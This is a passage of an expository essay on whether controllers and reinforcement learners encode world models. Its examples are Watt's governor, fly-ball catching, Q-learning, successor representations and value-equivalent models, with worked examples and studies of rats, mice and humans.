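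Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. Van Gelder had observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation, but those explanations, including his own, describe how the speed moves the arms and how the arms then move the valve. Bechtel pointed out that a flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Bechtel agreed with van Gelder that a mere correlation is not a representation, but argued that the angle is one because the valve mechanism uses it, and does so because it indicates the speed.

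Van Gelder's remaining arguments concern timing. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so the angle and the speed don't correlate well. Bechtel replies that this only makes the angle slightly wrong at times, which any theory of representation should allow. Van Gelder's deepest objection is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too complex for one to stand for the other. Bechtel sees no reason why a stand-in can't also affect the thing it stands for. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a psychologist who had long favoured van Gelder's argument, concedes that Bechtel may be right on one point.

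Bechtel's case that the arm angle represents the engine's speed is strong if the test is whether the governor uses the angle. If someone props the arms up while the engine is running slowly, the valve closes as though the engine were running fast. On stricter criteria, such as Ramsey's, the arms are only a relay, like a gun's firing pin. Both sides are arguing about the engine's present speed, though. Nothing in the governor corresponds to what would happen to the speed if the valve opened further. The computational governor would need that information for its two calculations, as figures for how pressure affects speed and how the valve affects pressure, which an engineer could read and change. So even if Bechtel is right, the governor represents the engine's speed but has no model of its dynamics.

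An observer can learn very little about an engine's dynamics from a governor's success in controlling it. If we assume that the governor's purpose is to keep the engine's speed steady, we can infer that opening the valve speeds the engine up, since otherwise the linkage would make every disturbance worse. We can also infer that the engine doesn't respond too violently, since otherwise its speed would oscillate. Within those limits, the same governor works on many engines because it corrects errors as they arise, whatever their cause. An observer therefore can't identify the engine from the governor's behaviour.

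### Catching a fly ball

People may do some things in a similar way. A baseball outfielder often has to run a long way to catch a high fly ball. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the traditional explanation, in which the fielder sees how the ball sets off, simulates its flight internally, and goes to where it will land. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports a version of this view in which fielders such as Willie Mays look, predict, run to the spot at full speed and wait.

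In 1968 Seville Chapman showed that a fielder doesn't need to know where the ball will land. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains the idea with an imaginary upright screen in front of the fielder, on which we mark the ball's apparent position. If the mark climbs at a constant speed, the ball will reach the fielder. If the mark accelerates, the ball will go overhead, and if it slows, the ball will land in front of them.

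The mathematics is short. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that stays up for T seconds is at height ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is on course to meet it at a constant speed, the horizontal distance between them is v(T − t), where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up:

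tan(angle) = gt / 2v.

This grows at a constant rate. For example, suppose a ball stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres from the batter.

| Fielder | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stands where the ball will land | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Stands 20 m too far back | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Stands 10 m too close | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Starts 20 m too far back and runs in at 5 m/s | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

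A fielder who speeds up or slows down to keep the tangent of the ball's elevation angle increasing at a constant rate will get to the ball. The rule works for any value of g, so a fielder who relied on it could catch a ball on the Moon without changing it. An observer therefore can't infer the strength of gravity from catches made this way.

### Balls on impossible paths

Ordinary catches can't show which method people use, because the methods lead to similar running. Researchers have therefore used virtual reality to give balls unnatural flights. *How soccer players head the ball* reports an experiment in which the ball switched from a curved path to a straight one in mid-flight, which abruptly changed how fast the player's gaze was rising. About one reaction time later, players altered their speed in a way that brought the rate back close to its earlier value. This suggests that they steered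 by the angle of their gaze, and that they remembered and expected a certain pattern of change in it. An expectation about their own view is much less than a model of the ball's flight.

Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had twelve baseball and softball players wear headsets and run after virtual fly balls in a space 40 feet square, and made some balls follow physically impossible paths (Brown University, 2010). They tested whether players predict the landing point, run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line, or run so as to cancel any acceleration in the image, as Chapman's rule requires. The players' head and glove movements fitted Chapman's rule. The researchers concluded that vision guides the run "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2010).

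*Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes real balls that move almost as strangely. Hit nearly straight up with heavy spin, they loop near the top of their flight and pick up horizontal speed on the way down. Even professional fielders move back and forth under them, as they would if an optical rule were misleading them. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite these pop-ups as further evidence that fielders keep cancelling acceleration in extreme cases. But a fielder who predicted the landing point with a model that ignored spin would also make errors, so the errors are evidence only against the use of an accurate model.

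Fink's experiment has a similar weakness. It is good evidence that fielders don't make one prediction and run to the spot, but they could keep revising a prediction as they run. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) proposes a model that does this. The model divides the ball's real size by its apparent size to get its distance, then multiplies that by the rate at which the line of sight rises to get the ball's initial upward speed. Doubling that speed and dividing by g gives the time the ball will stay up. Unlike Chapman's rule, this calculation needs a value for g. Under normal gravity the two methods predict almost identical running, so Fink's experiment couldn't have distinguished them.

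Aguado and López-Moliner therefore had eleven participants each run after 900 virtual soccer balls in simulated gravity that was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. The balls landed three metres from the starting point, and each one vanished for the last tenth of its flight. Participants had to run to where they thought the ball would land and press a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. Gravity clearly affected their paths. For balls landing in front of them, stronger gravity made the paths curve more, whereas the optical rule predicts that they curve less. Giving the optical rule extra adjustable parameters didn't fix this. The predictive model fitted best when its value of g was a mixture of 19% Earth's gravity and 81% the simulated gravity. In the strongest gravity, a player using that mixture would overestimate the ball's flight time by just under 2%.

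The experimenters use the players' running to compute the gravity they seem to be allowing for, much as the observer recovered the misinformed planner's 0.71. As in that case, the result doesn't show that the players store the number. Years of playing on Earth could leave someone with running habits that are slightly wrong in stronger gravity, even if they store no value of g. Aguado and López-Moliner also lean against the view that the brain represents gravity internally. They suggest a combination of visual cues could indicate the simulated gravity during the flight.

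Hiding the ball removes the information that the optical rule depends on. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, had people use a mouse to move an outfielder on a screen while part of the ball's flight was invisible. People who had never seen the experiment's unnatural flights made the errors expected if they extrapolated using normal gravity. Those who had seen such flights in full took them into account. But Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, found no evidence of an internal model when people moved to intercept a target. They adjusted to the target's change of speed when they could see it, but turned by a constant angle when it disappeared. People may well have a lifetime's knowledge of falling objects, but not of targets that change speed in a laboratory.

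The optical rules and prediction may be compatible. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes work that treats catching as a problem of optimal control, in which an agent with uncertain vision chooses the best movements. Aguado and López-Moliner report that such an agent steers by what it sees or relies on prediction, depending on how uncertain its observations are and how long the ball is in flight. A person who runs exactly as Chapman's rule requires could therefore be following the rule or planning with a model.

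### What the designers knew

The knowledge that these machines lack went into their design. Watt knew that more steam makes an engine run faster, and he used this to decide which way the linkage should move the valve. Brooks's rule for avoiding obstacles depends on people moving slowly enough that an echo from a second ago is still useful. Evolution matched the cricket's ears to the song, and Webb and her colleagues did the same for the robot.

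Watt and the engineer who compiled the door's table both put knowledge into their designs, but the door's design needed an exact figure, while Watt's needed only a rough, general fact that stays true as the engine wears. Designs that rely on feedback last longer because they depend on less exact knowledge.

Some of the facts built into the robot are easy to read. The delay in its ears is 53 microseconds, a quarter of the song's wave period, so anyone who measured the delay could calculate the song's pitch. The delay also affects what the robot does, and if the males changed their pitch, an engineer could retune the ears to match. The delay would therefore count as a model that the robot encodes and uses if it represented the results of actions instead of a fixed feature of the song.

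### More goals, and things that are out of sight

Each of these machines has one goal, or a few that never change, so the recovery theorem doesn't apply to them. Adding goals wouldn't be enough to change that. An engineer could fit the governor with an adjustable spring that let an operator choose any speed, and the same feedback would work for every setting. Varying the setting would still reveal only that steam speeds the engine up. To learn more, an observer would have to offer the governor bets, such as one on whether the engine will reach a certain speed within ten seconds of the valve opening, and the governor has no way to respond to them.

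Fielders face a question of this kind when a ball is hit far away, because they have to decide whether to go for it. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) tried to extend Chapman's rule to this decision by adding limits on how fast a fielder can run and accelerate. They concluded that people don't judge catchability by cancelling optical acceleration. The rule guides a fielder's running, but even a fielder who follows it well may need something else to judge whether running is worthwhile.

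The most common objection to Brooks was that feedback can't deal with things that are absent. Bechtel gives long-range planning and decision making as examples, taken from the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio. Lecture notes on *Brooks* from the University at Buffalo add memory, reasoning and taking advice. Brooks believed the approach could eventually account for all of human intelligence, and called this an empirical question. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of this work, quotes Brooks's complaint that critics had read the original argument as ruling out all representation.

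Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory, helps show what extra goals require. It wandered around offices, following walls and recording landmarks such as a stretch of wall or a corridor. Each landmark had its own small process, connected to those for the neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, its process sent out a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour, and Toto set off in the direction from which the signal reached its current landmark. In keeping with Brooks's principles, Toto had no central map, but the connections recorded which landmark lay next in each direction. If someone cut a connection, Toto would take another route, as it should if a corridor were blocked. So Toto used a model of part of its dynamics, and an observer who sent it to enough destinations could recover some of that model from its routes.

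## Learners that store values and no model

Watt and Brooks worked out how their machines should respond and built the responses in, whereas the learner at the door has to find out by practice which actions lead to reward. Its method is close to Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 and many model-free agents still use.

Q-learning stores one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the number by this rule:

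Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in square brackets is the difference between the return the agent expected and the return it now has reason to expect.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the learner earns a reward of 1 when the door opens, which ends the attempt. When the door is shut, the learner's estimates are 0.5 for pushing and 0.4 for pulling. It pushes and the door sticks. It gets no reward, and its best estimate from a shut door is still 0.5, so the new evidence is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The estimate for pushing becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.5) = 0.495. The next push opens the door, so the new evidence is worth 1 and the estimate rises to 0.5455. After long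 practice, with α gradually shrinking, the estimates settle near 0.959 for pushing and 0.863 for pulling, which only wastes a turn.

Each time, the learner saw where the door ended up, used that state to look up a value, and then discarded the state. No stored number predicts that a push will open the door. The 0.959 combines how often pushes work, how much reward an open door gives and how heavily the learner discounts delay.

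### When a value is a probability

Now set γ to 0, and pay 1 if the door is open at the next step and 0 if it isn't. The future drops out of the rule, which moves the estimate towards 1 after every success and towards 0 after every failure. The estimate therefore settles at the average of these ones and zeros, which is the proportion of successes. For any target state g,

Q(s, a, g) = P(g | s, a).

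A learner that practises every such target has stored the whole transition function. In the door example, this takes eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and target. *Temporal Difference Models* (2018) describes the knowledge in values learned for many targets as "intriguingly close to a model".

The match is exact only when γ = 0, which gives the future no weight. For larger γ, *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) proves that a suitably scaled value is the chance of finding the agent at the target at a randomly chosen later time, with sooner times more likely to be chosen. That chance depends on the agent's later choices as well as on the door.

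The theorem on immediate goals implies that no observer could recover these dynamics from the learner's choices, because the choices show only which action is better for each target. The table of ten-try bets is the opposite case, since the dynamics can be recovered from it but are hardly encoded in it.

The theorem assumes an agent that always takes the best action. Many learners explore instead, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T sets how random they are. With T = 0.5, a learner that values pushing at 0.7 and pulling at 0 would push 80% of the time. If pushes almost never worked, it would push about half the time. An observer who knew T could calculate the difference between the two values, which at this door is the value of pushing, 0.7.

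### Solving for the dynamics

When γ is above 0, the dynamics are harder to recover from the values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) relates the two through a set of linear equations, M P = Q, for each state and action. P lists the unknown probabilities of the next states, and Q lists the action's value for each goal. Each entry of M is the reward for arriving in a given state under a given goal, plus the discounted value of continuing from there. With γ = 0 and one target per state, M is the identity matrix, so P equals Q.

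For the learner with γ = 0.9, one equation gives p, the chance that a push works. Solving 0.959 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.863, where 0.863 is 0.9 × 0.959, gives p = 0.7. But a small error in the learned value changes p a lot. If the learner had stopped practising when its estimate for pushing was 0.94, the same calculation would give 0.61.

One goal is enough here because a push has only two possible results. If a push could also leave the door ajar, there would be two unknown probabilities but only one equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that when outcomes are random, a varied enough set of goals determines the dynamics once there are as many goals as states. A single reward generally doesn't determine them, even if someone knows its values under every policy and discount factor.

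In a deterministic environment, the values learned for a single reward function can be enough to recover the transitions. In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) subtracts the reward from an action's value, divides by the discount factor γ, and looks for the state with the resulting value. This is the next state if no two states have the same value. But in a maze with a single reward at the exit, all places equally far from the exit have the same value. Letcher and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to the rewards almost always breaks such ties.

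They also tested the idea on neural networks using P-learning, which holds an agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the two agree. One agent had learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The model was probably accurate because Q-learning trains each value estimate to agree with the estimates for later states, and P-learning relies more on that agreement than on accurate values. A planner using the extracted model then did nearly as well as possible on new goals, including reaching a set angular velocity.

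Letcher and colleagues call this a hidden ability of the agent, but the agent could not pursue a velocity on its own. Someone had to supply the rewards and the discount factor, train a model to fit the values, and plan with it. This procedure is fixed but much more complex than looking up a 0.7, so the agent encodes its model more weakly than the learner with γ = 0 does. In another test, models extracted from agents trained on positions and on velocities in a car-driving task were 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. The agents may have learned the same thing, or the extraction method may have introduced the same errors both times.

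### What a value network knows about diamonds

A network can also encode knowledge of how a game works without predicting its next state. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a model-free agent on Crafter, a simple survival game where a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They edited game states and compared the agent's estimates of future reward. In 95.6% of cases, the estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe present than with one or both missing.

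The network has therefore learned a rule of the game and not just that diamonds are good. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it contains a world model. But the test shows only that the network rates a state more highly when a diamond is obtainable, not that it predicts the next state, in which the diamond would be in the player's inventory and gone from the map. This kind of agent also uses its value network only to train a separate policy network, so altering the value network after training would not change the agent's actions. The policy network itself might still contain something like a plan, since researchers have found signs of planning in some model-free networks.

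### Stored experience

Many model-free agents use experience replay. They store past transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and apply the learning rule to them repeatedly. Suppose the learner at the door has stored a hundred pushes against the shut door, 70 of which worked. Counting them gives an estimated success rate of 0.7, and drawing one at random simulates a push. Adamczyk calls such a store the simplest model of the dynamics, a lookup table of what happened next.

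van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that an agent with replay can plan, if planning means using more computation, without new data, to improve behaviour. If an agent had a perfect model of the transitions it had seen, but used it only to generate steps from states it had visited, its learning would be indistinguishable from replay. The main difference is that nobody can ask a store of transitions about a state that isn't in it.

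Replay makes the learner at the door more like the planner. After the hinge rusts, a learner without replay has to practise every goal again, but a learner with replay can store some pushes at the rusty door and score each one against every goal, so a few dozen pushes correct all its estimates. If someone rewrote the old records so that only 20 of the hundred pushes worked, further replay would move the learner's choices to suit a door that opens 20% of the time. The learner therefore uses a model while it is still learning. Once learning stops, deleting the records doesn't change how it acts.

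Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two agents on 26 Atari games, with about 100,000 actions, or two hours of play, in each. SimPLe learned only from experience generated by its own neural network model, while Rainbow replayed real experience. Rainbow matched SimPLe's final score after 70,000 actions, scored about 25% higher by the end, and did better in 17 of the games. The researchers had adjusted Rainbow's settings for short training, and it did badly with its original settings. The result covers only these two programs, but it shows that SimPLe owed less of its efficiency to its learned model than it seemed.

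Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) reply in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a learned model can generalize in ways that values can't. They prove that, in deterministic worlds, calculating values from the models that fit the data rules out at least as many wrong values as applying Q-learning's condition directly to the data. The advantage disappears if any action in any state might lead anywhere, because one transition then gives no evidence about another.

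The experiment used mazes of nine cells. Every agent trained on all the mazes with one wall, plus some transitions from mazes with two. When those extra transitions covered only the path to the goal, the agent with replay failed and the agents with a learned model succeeded. The model had learned that a move fails if there is a wall in the cell ahead, which is true however many walls there are. The replay agent had seen no wrong turns in the two-wall mazes, and it wrongly carried over preferences from the one-wall mazes.

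Young and colleagues also cite a definition under which a model-free algorithm can distinguish two states only if their action values differ in at least one of its candidate environments. Q-learning on a fixed store of transitions is model-free by this definition, although van Hasselt and colleagues count it as planning with a limited model. Current designs mix model-free and model-based methods further. The five agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) all store real experience, train a model on it, and then train their policies on what the model generates.

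### Rats, mazes and levers

Psychologists have long tried to tell the two kinds of learner apart by behaviour alone. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found any improved little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day, and on the twelfth made about as few errors as the rats that had found it every day. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the layout without reward.

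Simple Q-learning can't do this. Without reward, all its estimates stay at zero, and the first meal changes only the estimate for the final turn. The value then spreads back one turn per run. But a learner that replayed its unrewarded exploration overnight could do it, because it could spread the value through the whole maze before the next run.

Another test changes what a reward is worth. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard design. An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food. The experimenters then pair one food with illness, away from the levers. When they let the animal press either lever again, they deliver no food, so that it can't learn new values for the levers. An animal that predicts which food each lever brings will avoid the lever for the food paired with illness, while one that stored only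 a value for each lever will press both as before. Early in training, animals avoid the lever for the food paired with illness. After long training, under some conditions, they don't, and researchers have usually interpreted this as a switch to model-free habit.

Devaluation shows that a record of what each lever leads to influences the animal's choice. The procedure changes the animal's goals but not the dynamics, so it is a weaker test than the rusty hinge.

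### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats this kind of test on every trial. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. In each pair, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to coloured screen a 70% of the time and to coloured screen b otherwise, and the probabilities were reversed for B. Each screen offered two more options, which paid money with slowly changing probabilities.

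A model-free learner and a planner respond differently after choosing A, landing on screen b by chance, and winning. The model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. The planner credits b and becomes more likely to switch to B, which usually leads there. If the value of b rises by 0.1, the planner's value for B rises by 0.07 and its value for A by only 0.03.

People used both model-free and model-based strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if they had reached the screen by the rare route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region linked to reward, also reflected a mixture, in proportions that matched people's choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect model-free values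 alone.

### Habits that look like plans

Planning brings little benefit in this task. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner and a simple model-free learner at their best settings, and each won about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. To make planning worthwhile, they simplified the task. They made the usual route 80% likely, offered one option on each screen, and set the chances of winning at 80% on one screen and 20% on the other, swapping them every 50 trials. The planner then won 65% of trials and the model-free learner 59%.

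This version also let model-free agents imitate planning. One such agent used an ordinary model-free rule to learn eight values, one for each combination of the last screen, a win or a loss, and the next choice. It learned to choose A after a win on a or a loss on b, and B otherwise. Like a planner, it therefore switched after a win by the rare route. But it responded only to the last trial, so an analysis of earlier trials can distinguish it from a planner.

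A more sophisticated agent used all its past wins and losses to estimate which screen was currently better, then chose A for screen a and B for screen b. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar. Fitting both models to 100,000 simulated trials could tell them apart, but Akam and colleagues warn that real experiments are smaller and messier. The agent represents a hidden fact about the present and responds to it using a two-row table that doesn't include the chance that A leads to a.

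The simplest model-free learner can produce the planner's pattern when researchers alter the task. In the simplified version, this happened because good choices tend to be followed both by the usual route and by a win. A statistical correction removes this effect. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that other small changes in design can also make model-free agents look model-based. Akam and colleagues doubt that model-free strategies of this kind explain most of the human results, since the participants had only about 200 trials and had learned the task's structure from instructions. Animals are more likely to learn them because they train for thousands of trials.

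Akam and colleagues suggested occasionally swapping the routes, so that A comes to lead mostly to b. A planner that keeps track of the routes adjusts easily, but the two-row table becomes wrong. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment with such swaps. The swaps make it harder to imitate a planner, but an agent that also tracked which routes were in force could still do so with four rows.

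Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice on a version without swaps and collected 181,323 trials. Adjusted versions of the planner and of the agent with the two-row table both fitted the choices, so the researchers could not decide between them from behaviour. They therefore recorded the activity of dopamine neurons, which tends to rise when an animal's prospects improve. After a reward at one port, the response to reaching the other port on the next trial was smaller. The mice had apparently inferred that when one port is good the other is bad. The usual kind of planner doesn't infer this because it learns each port's value separately. But a planner that made the same inference would produce the same signal, so the recordings don't show whether the mice predicted where each choice would lead.

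## Successor, value-equivalent and partial models

A planner predicts what each action will do, while a model-free learner predicts only how well each action will serve a goal. Many agents store something in between. A successor representation records which states an agent can expect to visit over the long run if it follows its current policy. A value-equivalent model predicts the value of each action correctly but may be wrong about where the action leads. A partial model leaves out some actions, situations or features of the world.

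### Counting future visits

Suppose the door opens on 80% of pushes. An agent always pushes the door when it is shut. When it is open, the agent pulls it 60% of the time and pushes it otherwise. Under this policy, the door's state changes with the probabilities below, where the first row and column stand for shut and the second for open.

P = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4]]

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table M of expected future visits. The entry M(s, s′) adds up the chances of finding the agent in state s′ now, at the next step, at the step after that, and so on, if it starts in s. A visit t steps ahead counts only γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The chances after one step are P and after two steps P², so

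M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where the identity matrix I counts the present moment. With γ = 0.5, this gives

M = [[1.33, 0.67], [0.5, 1.5]].

When the door is shut, the agent expects 1.33 discounted moments with it shut, including the current one, and 0.67 with it open. Each row adds up to 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

To value a state, the agent multiplies its expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results. If every moment with the door open pays £1, a shut door is worth £0.67 and an open one £1.50. If shut moments pay £1 instead, the values become £1.33 and £0.50. The agent can calculate these new values without more practice, which is why *Reward Bases* describes the method as allowing instantaneous revaluation.

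To choose an action, the agent needs a row of expected visits for each action, assuming that it returns to its usual policy afterwards.

| Door now | Action now | Expected visits to shut | Expected visits to open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut | Push | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Shut | Pull | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Open | Push | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Open | Pull | 0.67 | 1.33 |

When open moments are rewarded, pushing has the higher value in both states, and when shut moments are rewarded, pulling does. The agent makes the right choice in all four cases without using a prediction of the next state, and the table does not contain the number 0.8.

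The agent can learn M in much the same way as Q-learning learns values. After each move from s to s′, it adjusts the row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)],

where α is the learning rate and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere. The rule is Q-learning's with visits in place of rewards, except that it follows the agent's actual policy instead of the best one. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this similarity to explain how an animal's brain could produce seemingly model-based choices with model-free machinery.

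### Getting the dynamics back

Anyone who has M and knows γ can recover P exactly, because M⁻¹ = I − γP and therefore

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

In the example, M⁻¹ is [[0.9, −0.4], [−0.3, 0.8]]. Subtracting it from I gives [[0.1, 0.4], [0.3, 0.2]], and dividing by 0.5 gives the original P. Even if we first round the entries of M to two decimal places, every recovered probability is within 0.01 of its true value.

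But this P describes the door under one policy. Its 0.8 depends only on the door, since the agent always pushes when the door is shut, but its 0.6 is how often the agent pulls an open door, since a pull always shuts it. An agent that never pulled would have the same M if an open door blew shut 60% of the time.

The table with a row for each action removes this ambiguity. To recover an action's effects, we subtract 1 from the current state's entry in its row, multiply by M⁻¹ and divide by γ. For pushing a shut door, the row (1.33, 0.67) becomes (0.33, 0.67) and then (0.2, 0.8), the probabilities that the door stays shut or opens, whatever the agent's policy. So an agent with this table encodes all of the door's dynamics, though less directly than the planner. The calculation is quick with two states, but with a thousand it requires inverting a matrix with a million entries.

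An observer could also recover M from the agent's choices. When the door is shut, the observer offers the agent a choice between £1 for every moment the door is open and some other sum for every moment it is shut. The agent switches when that sum reaches 50p, because 0.67 × £1 equals 1.33 × £0.50. Since each row adds up to 2, the switching point determines the whole row. When the door is open, the agent switches at £3, which gives the other row. The observer has to know γ and assume that the agent values both offers under its usual policy. As before, the resulting P reflects both the door and the agent's habits. The ten-try bets would not work here, because M doesn't record how many pushes have succeeded.

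### A new reward and a rusty hinge

If the hinge rusts so that a push works only 20% of the time, one row of P changes, but every entry of M does:

M = [[1.78, 0.22], [0.67, 1.33]].

When a door's hinge rusts, a planner only has to correct its row for pushing the shut door, while an agent with a successor representation has to relearn its whole table, M. A run of failed pushes corrects M's row for the shut door, but the row for the open door still includes expected visits learned when the hinge moved easily. That row stays wrong until the agent has gone from open to shut again, probably many times. If an engineer replaced M with the table for the rusty door, the agent's valuations would suit that door. The agent therefore uses M as a model of where its policy leads, but nobody can correct that model by changing a single entry.

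This gives a behavioural test that can distinguish the successor representation from planning. Neither the two-step task nor devaluing a food can do this, because both kinds of agent know which outcomes tend to follow an action and can look up what those outcomes are now worth. Testing whether rats learn a maze without reward can't either. If they had stored expected visits while exploring, the first meal would immediately give a value to every place from which they tended to reach the food. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies this idea to unrewarded learning, which ought to depend on how an animal moved as it explored.

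Momennejad and colleagues (2017) separately changed the rewards in a task and the order of its pictures. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, then watched only the last two pictures of each sequence again. In some games the researchers had swapped the rewards before this second viewing. In others they had swapped the final pictures, so that each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending. In control games they had changed nothing. Participants then rated which opening picture they preferred. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains, researchers traditionally took a change of preference after either swap as a sign of model-based learning, since participants did not see the opening pictures again before rating them.

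A planner would change its preference whether the rewards or the final pictures were swapped, and a simple Q-learner would change it in neither case. An agent with a successor representation would adjust to swapped rewards, because it still correctly predicts which final picture follows each opening one. It would not adjust to swapped pictures, because its stored predictions still link each opening picture to the old final one. The participants changed their preferences in both cases, but more after swapped rewards, and they took longer to answer after swapped pictures.

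The second experiment tested whether people simply find new connections harder to learn than new rewards. In a game, players moved through the rooms of a castle, going from the first room to one of two middle rooms and from there to a room with a reward. They first learned that the best reward lay beyond one of the middle rooms. In one condition, the researchers then put a large new reward in a room beyond the other. Starting from the middle rooms, players found it, and only had to learn about a reward. But an agent with a successor representation would still choose badly in the first room, because its expected visits assume that it will leave the other middle room by the old exit. Players did about as poorly at this as when the connections changed, and more of them switched correctly when the researchers only altered a reward on a familiar route. The difficulty therefore doesn't seem to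 come from learning new connections.

Momennejad and colleagues found that a mixture of planning and a successor representation fitted the results best. They point out that a learner might also produce the pattern by replaying or simulating experience between stages, which would update some of its expected visits. The experiments are good evidence that people don't recompute everything from one-step predictions, but weaker evidence for this particular mixture. How people would learn a successor representation is also uncertain. Researchers have often assumed a rule like the one above, which corrects predictions only for the state the agent has just left. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, used people's reaction times to compare this rule with ones that also correct predictions for states visited earlier.

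### The same value from different dynamics

A successor representation still tracks states, whereas a value-equivalent model keeps only what matters to value. Suppose an agent in a hall can walk through a door that leads, with equal chance, to a left room worth 4 or a right room worth 2. Walking through is worth 3 on average. If the agent's model predicts that the door always leads to a middle room worth 3, the prediction is false every time, but the model gives the action the right value. A planner that uses the model will therefore choose correctly between this door and any other option.

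Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a worth to each state, a model produces an updated worth for state s, which is the average of

r + γv(s′)

over the actions that π takes and the next states that the model predicts. Here r is the immediate reward. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

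In the example, a model assigns probabilities to the left, right and middle rooms. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the value must be 3. Every model that gives the left and right rooms the same probability, and the middle room the rest, meets both conditions. So the probabilities could be 50%, 50% and 0%, or 10%, 10% and 80%.

A new goal distinguishes between these models. Suppose the agent now has to reach the middle room, and it could also take a corridor that gets there 40% of the time. Under the model that always predicts the middle room, the door is certain to succeed, so the agent takes it and never arrives. If a model must also give the right value for this goal, only the true probabilities qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. Letcher and colleagues relied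 on the same fact to extract dynamics from the values of many goals.

Value-equivalent models are useful because a small model can't get everything right. Grimm and colleagues limited the size of their models and trained some to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to be value equivalent. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models generally did better in small navigation and ball-catching tasks and in balancing a pole on a cart, especially when the models were very small.

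Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement. For a fixed reward, the model only had to give every policy the right long-run value. It no longer had to give the right update for every function. Even with all policies included, many models can meet this requirement, and planning perfectly with any of them gives a policy that is also best in the real environment. In a grid of four connected rooms, one such model let the agent move diagonally, which the real grid forbids, but its errors balanced out so that every policy still had the right value.

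An agent that plans with the diagonal model explicitly encodes the model's false transitions and uses them for every choice. An observer who watched it pursue its one goal could not tell it from an agent with the true map, since both choose equally good routes. To tell them apart, the observer would need to test goals that depend on the difference between the maps, such as reaching a particular square in the fewest moves, which the agent with the diagonal model would fail to do.

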